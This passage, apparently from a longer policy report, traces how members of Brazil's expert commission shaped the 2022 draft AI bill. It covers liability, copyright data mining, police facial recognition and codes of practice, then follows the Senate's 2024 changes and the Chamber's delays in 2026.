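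Mendes's firmest reply came in July 2025, in a newspaper article with Bioni and Virgilio Almeida, a former federal secretary for information technology policy who had spoken on the first panel of the hearings. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) argued in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* that the bill the Senate had passed was in no way a copy. They wrote that senators had gone through four substitute texts, and that criticism of the European law could not simply be applied to the Brazilian bill. They described the European law as prescriptive, more than 200 pages long and centrally supervised, and the Brazilian bill as less prescriptive and reliant on existing sector regulators, coordinated by the ANPD.

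"Less prescriptive" is open to challenge. A month earlier, *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), by the Rio de Janeiro technology policy institute ITS Rio, had counted 68 obligations in the Brazilian bill, more than in the European law. The count depends on how duties are grouped and doesn't measure how detailed each one is, so a bill with more duties can still leave companies freer in how they meet them. But the figure makes it harder to present the Brazilian bill as plainly the lighter of the two.

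Mendes had conceded more in December 2023, writing with Beatriz Kira, a law scholar at the University of Sussex. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Kira (2023) acknowledged that the bill "mirrors the EU AI Act in many aspects", including its list of high-risk uses and its ban on social scoring. They denied that it was a legal transplant or merely a case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. They argued that the bill differed from the EU act by giving individuals rights they could enforce before courts and regulators, and by including rules on liability.

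The commission's papers support this more limited defence. On 30 March 2022 Cueva gave examples of banned or closely regulated practices from the European drafts. Two of them, subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities linked to age or disability, became the first two bans in the Brazilian draft, and the wording of the second is very similar. When Mendes presented these bans in December, she compared them to practices that Brazil's consumer code already prohibited. That comparison may fairly describe their legal effect, but their wording almost certainly came from Europe. The chapter on rights is much better evidence of independent work.

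The firmer reply does not contradict the earlier concession, because the Senate had rewritten the bill by 2025 and the two replies are about different texts. But the emphasis changed. In May 2022 Mendes insisted that compensation after harm was not enough and that the law also needed duties that applied beforehand. The 2025 article criticises Europe for relying on rigid rules set in advance and praises Brazil for regulating uses after the fact. Three people signed the article, so the change cannot be attributed to her alone.

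### What she wanted from Congress

By July 2025 the bill was with the Chamber of Deputies, and Bioni and colleagues asked deputies to improve it rather than start again. They wanted shared data spaces for training AI, a stronger role for the competition authority CADE, and money for digital literacy and for licensing copyrighted data. They also asked for support for open systems and a compulsory periodic review of the national AI plan.

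They warned against using a law from the state of Goiás as the national model. They argued that it put the rights of developers and operators first and left enforcement to a unit under the state government, where politicians could interfere. They compared the law to Texas's strategy of deregulating to attract technology companies.

The Chamber has yet to act on these requests. In June, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president had postponed the vote. In October, Senado Notícias (2026) reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* that 37 other proposals were attached to the bill.

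She made her sharpest criticism of a proposed change while the bill was in the Senate. In December 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a version without the chapters on rights and governance or the impact assessments. Mendes and Kira called this a setback and were especially surprised at the loss of impact assessments, which they considered the foundation of any risk-based approach. Pontes had chaired the start of the October hearing at which Mendes defended those same parts of the bill.

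She and Kira hoped that Gomes's next version of the jurists' draft would cover generative AI, classify risks in more detail and specify how people could exercise their rights. They also wanted Congress to discuss the systems that recommend content on social media. The EU had left these systems off its high-risk list because another European law already dealt with them. They pointed out that Brazil had no such law and that its bill on platforms had stalled, with municipal elections due in 2024.

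## What members asked for, what the draft contained and what they did next

At the commission's first meeting, on 30 March 2022, Cueva gave each member about three minutes to speak. Some kept to general hopes, but others named specific things they wanted the law to include or leave out. Senado Federal's transcript records these requests, many of which reappear in the draft of 6 December.

A match between a member's request and the draft does not prove that the member wrote or even prompted the provision. The commission also heard dozens of outside speakers and received more than a hundred written submissions, many on the same points, and its members were following the European drafts. The mismatches are in some ways more informative, because they show what members were willing to accept without having asked for it.

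### Who pays when an AI system does harm

Medon, who spoke last, borrowed the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea that people who seem to be dealing with robots and AI systems are really dealing with the human beings behind them. He concluded that the law must not let those human beings escape responsibility, and that victims should receive full compensation. But he rejected choosing a single liability regime in advance, fault-based or not, because AI is not a single thing. He also warned that careless rules could hold back technology and business.

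Under the draft printed in Senado Federal's final report, a supplier or operator that causes harm must repair it in full, however autonomous the AI system was. If the system is high risk or excessive risk, liability is strict, so the victim does not have to show fault, and each supplier or operator is liable for its own share of the harm. For other systems, the draft presumes fault, and the supplier or operator has to disprove it. Suppliers and operators avoid liability if they prove that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside chance event.

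This is close to what Medon wanted, though more than two regimes would arguably have fit his argument better. A hiring system and a self-driving car are both high risk under the draft, but they harm people in very different ways.

Consumer cases form a third regime because they stay under Brazil's consumer code. Mendes told the members on 1 December that the code's strict and joint liability would not change, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. Under joint liability, a victim can claim the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible instead of collecting a share from each. A bank customer harmed by a faulty credit score would normally rely on the consumer code. The draft's own rules would matter more to someone like a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly screened out.

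Lima Marques had asked in March that the new law connect with existing ones and preserve what they had achieved. The draft does this in several places besides liability. For example, its fines do not replace the penalties in the consumer code. But Mendes acknowledged that Bismarck's bill had also left consumer liability unchanged, so that rule had been proposed before Lima Marques spoke.

### Copyright, facial recognition and AI in government

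Valente raised three subjects that she thought had received too little attention. One was copyright in the databases that developers use. Several countries, mostly rich ones, had passed laws allowing people to mine protected material for research and development, but Brazil had not. She said this left Brazilian developers unsure of the law and with poorer, less diverse data, which made discrimination more likely. It also put them at a disadvantage, since foreigners could mine Brazilian data in countries that allowed it, while Brazilians could not do so at home.

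In response, Article 42 of the draft lets research and journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries copy works automatically to extract patterns from them. They may not simply reproduce a work, use more of it than they need, unjustifiably harm the owner's economic interests or compete with the work's normal exploitation. Another paragraph extends the permission to other analytical uses, so a commercial developer could also rely on it, provided the developer obtained the works lawfully and did not communicate them to the public.

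Valente led the subgroup on innovation, and article 42 is in the draft's innovation section, so the link between what Valente asked for and what the draft says is stronger than for most members. Article 42 leaves the courts the difficult question of how to treat a model that generates articles or pictures and takes business from the people whose works it learned from, even if it never reproduces those works.

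She also wanted the commission to consider outright bans, and mentioned that several jurisdictions were debating a ban on police use of facial recognition. The draft restricts this use but doesn't ban it. Under article 15, the police may continuously identify people at a distance in public places only if a separate federal law allows it and a judge authorises it in connection with the prosecution of a particular person. Even then, they may do so only for crimes with a maximum sentence of over two years, to find victims or missing people, or when a crime is in progress. An official must check the system's match before anyone acts on it.

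Until Congress passed that separate law, article 15 would work as a ban. In the explanatory statement, the commission attributed the article to the danger many contributors had described, which is a reason not to credit Valente alone. The article's conditions can also be hard to meet together, because a search for a missing person may involve no prosecution and a crime in progress leaves little time to find a judge. Comparing a single photograph with a police database after the event would probably fall outside the article, because that is not continuous identification, but the system would still be high risk.

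Valente's remaining subject was AI in government, especially where it affects vulnerable people. Article 21 requires public bodies to record who used a high-risk system, in which case and for what purpose. They must also publish their preliminary assessments of all AI systems, whatever their level of risk. If they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks identified in an impact assessment, they must stop using the system. The draft places no equivalent duty on private companies.

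### Codes of practice and the authority

Keller and Wimmer seemed to disagree about industry self-regulation. Wimmer thought that no single law would settle the subject and that Brazil should leave room for self-regulation, codes of conduct and rules that companies and the state write together. Article 3 of the bill then under discussion encouraged self-regulation, and Keller warned against this. She said that specialists advised against it where fundamental rights were at stake, and that having rules did not show that anyone followed them. But she was open to mixed arrangements for some sectors and levels of risk, and credited Wimmer with suggesting them.

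The draft gives each of them something. Companies may write codes of practice, alone or through associations. If a company voluntarily adopts one, the authority considers this when setting a penalty and may treat it as a sign of good faith. A code does not replace any duty in the law, which should have reassured Keller. But her worry about compliance remains, because the authority may review and approve codes but does not have to. A company could adopt a weak code mainly in the hope of a smaller fine.

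Keller had also asked for rights backed by procedures and for a way to contest the use of AI systems. The draft contains both, although Wimmer's subgroup was assigned to draft the rights.

Alves was more concerned with enforcement. He said that, whatever the quality of the rules, the commission had to think about the state's role in supervising companies and giving them reasons to comply. The draft allows fines of up to R$50 million per infringement. Fines for private companies are further limited to 2% of their group's Brazilian revenue in the previous year. The authority can also suspend a system or forbid a company to process particular databases.

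The commission left the choice of authority to the executive branch. Mendes explained on 1 December that an authority was needed to receive the impact assessments, update the high-risk list and check that companies complied with the law. The draft makes it the central body and requires it to coordinate with sector regulators. It must belong to the federal administration, but the draft does not guarantee its independence from the government, even though it would also supervise government bodies. The ANPD, where Wimmer worked, was an obvious candidate, but the draft neither names it nor rules it out.

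### Investment, jobs and the environment

Maranhão told the first meeting that attempts to regulate a technology usually start from its risks. He wanted the commission to give the benefits equal attention and to encourage public and private investment, partly by reducing bureaucracy. Sombra made a similar case, citing a research estimate from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution, that AI could add up to 7% to Brazil's GDP by about 2030.

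The draft contains measures to encourage innovation, though none of them provides money. Apart from data mining, the main one is the regulatory sandbox, a trial that the authority allows a company to run under supervision. Companies in a sandbox remain liable for harm to others. The authority may also set simpler procedures for small firms and start-ups.

The members had confined the draft to relations between those who supply or operate AI, those who use it and those it affects. On 1 December Maranhão listed the environment, employment, the channelling of investment and public-private partnerships as subjects for later debate, although he had called for investment in March. He presented the omissions as a deliberate choice in line with foreign practice. The commission had some reason to leave investment out, since industrial policy does not fit well in a law on companies' duties.

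### Human control and trade-offs

In his opening speech, Doneda compared AI to the Golem of Jewish legend, a soulless being that people made to serve them and that could grow beyond its maker's control. He feared that people would hand fundamental decisions to automated systems, which would weaken human control, human skills and self-determination. He still wanted rules that would encourage the use of AI as well as reduce its risks.

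Article 11 of the draft comes closest to his concern. If a decision could be irreversible or put someone's life or physical safety at risk, a human must be meaningfully involved and make the final decision. The people who supervise a high-risk system must also know that humans tend to trust automated results too much. These rules are stricter than the general right to human review, which does not apply when review is impossible.

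Frazão said that regulating AI meant managing a series of trade-offs, and that the hard questions were how, why and when to do it. Pinheiro agreed and added that the choices involved were political as well as technical. In the explanatory statement, however, the commission started from the premise that there was no trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and creating economic value.

These positions are closer than they look, because the commission defined a trade-off as a choice between mutually exclusive things. A law can serve both rights and innovation overall and still give up some of one for the other in particular articles, as the draft repeatedly does. It lets companies keep trade secrets out of published impact assessments, which protects their investment but limits public scrutiny. Strict liability makes compensation more certain for victims but makes high-risk products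 more expensive to launch. Frazão's account therefore describes the draft's individual articles better, while the commission's premise is more convincing as a statement of its aims.

### How the Senate changed the draft

Members expected Congress to alter their work. On 1 December Medon said the draft was not a finished work, and on 6 December, according to Senado Federal's transcript, Sombra called it a starting point that would need further discussion and changes. Alves viewed the Chamber's earlier bill more favourably than some of his colleagues did. In December he called it already quite interesting and said the commission had added value to it.

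After Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023, a temporary Senate committee took it up, with Carlos Viana as chair and Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Senators proposed 198 amendments. Gomes accepted fewer than thirty in full and about twice as many in part. He presented his final changes on 5 December 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 05/12/2024* (2024), and the full Senate passed the bill later that month.

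| Subject | Commission's draft, 2022 | Gomes's text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every system | Good practice |
| High-risk list | Closed, but the authority may add to it | Open list of examples |
| Enforcement | Central authority, coordinating with sector regulators | Sector regulators, with the central authority acting where a sector has none |
| General-purpose AI | Supplier's preliminary assessment must cover the intended uses | Extra duties for general-purpose and generative systems that pose systemic risk |
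| Child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on systems intended to produce or spread it |
| Workers | Respect for labour rights as a founding principle | Guidelines for public policy, including training |

The change to preliminary assessments was large because the commission had made them the first step in deciding which duties applied. Gomes told senators that he had considerably relaxed the rules on preliminary and impact assessments out of respect for economic freedom. Frazão had described this kind of trade-off. Some of the amendments behind the change came from Marcos Pontes, who a year earlier had proposed a version without impact assessments. Gomes kept impact assessments in his text, but with fewer requirements.

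In 2022, Mendes had wanted a closed list of high-risk uses so that companies would know what it covered. Gomes disagreed, arguing that a fixed list would go out of date and give an unfair advantage to companies whose dangerous uses were not on it. The practical difference may be small, since the commission had also let the authority add uses, and Gomes strengthened regulators' duty to give reasons when they do so.

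Gomes also took AI systems in internet applications, such as social networks, off the high-risk list. Under his changes, harm to the democratic process or to the integrity of information would no longer be grounds for adding new uses to the list. He defended both changes as protecting freedom of expression.

The guidelines on workers partly filled one of the gaps Maranhão had identified, though Gomes called them minimum guarantees that only guided public policy. Gomes also rejected a proposal for special free-trade zones for AI data centres, because tax-free imports might hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

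Gomes thanked supporters including the banking federation, the national industry confederation and the digital-rights coalition that had criticised the commission's membership in 2022. He also thanked Mendes by name.

The Senate had weakened part of the work Bioni coordinated as leader of the subgroup on risk and impact assessments. Even so, he signed the July 2025 newspaper article with Mendes that defended the Senate's bill. He may have disliked some of the changes but preferred a weaker bill that had passed one house to starting again.

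That article noted that the ANPD would coordinate the sector regulators under the Senate's bill. Wimmer had asked in March 2022 for a law that preserved the gains of the LGPD. Giving the data protection authority this role fits her request, but it is not evidence that she sought the role for her agency.

### Delay in the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies gave the bill to a special committee, which held hearings in 2025. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On that day he postponed the vote. Motta said the text was still being written and had to wait for talks with the Senate, according to Lins. The deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was writing the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana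 e condiciona a alinhamento*.

Consulting the Senate first was practical because the bill goes back to the senators if deputies change it, as Gomes had reminded his committee in 2024. By July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had to comply with the electoral court's AI rules for the campaign.

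Copyright, which Valente had described in 2022 as important but neglected, was by then a central issue. In August, experts and government representatives argued that the law should protect journalism and authors' rights without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber. Senado Notícias reported that Congress was also considering a separate bill on the governance of AI in the public sector, another subject Valente had raised at the first meeting.
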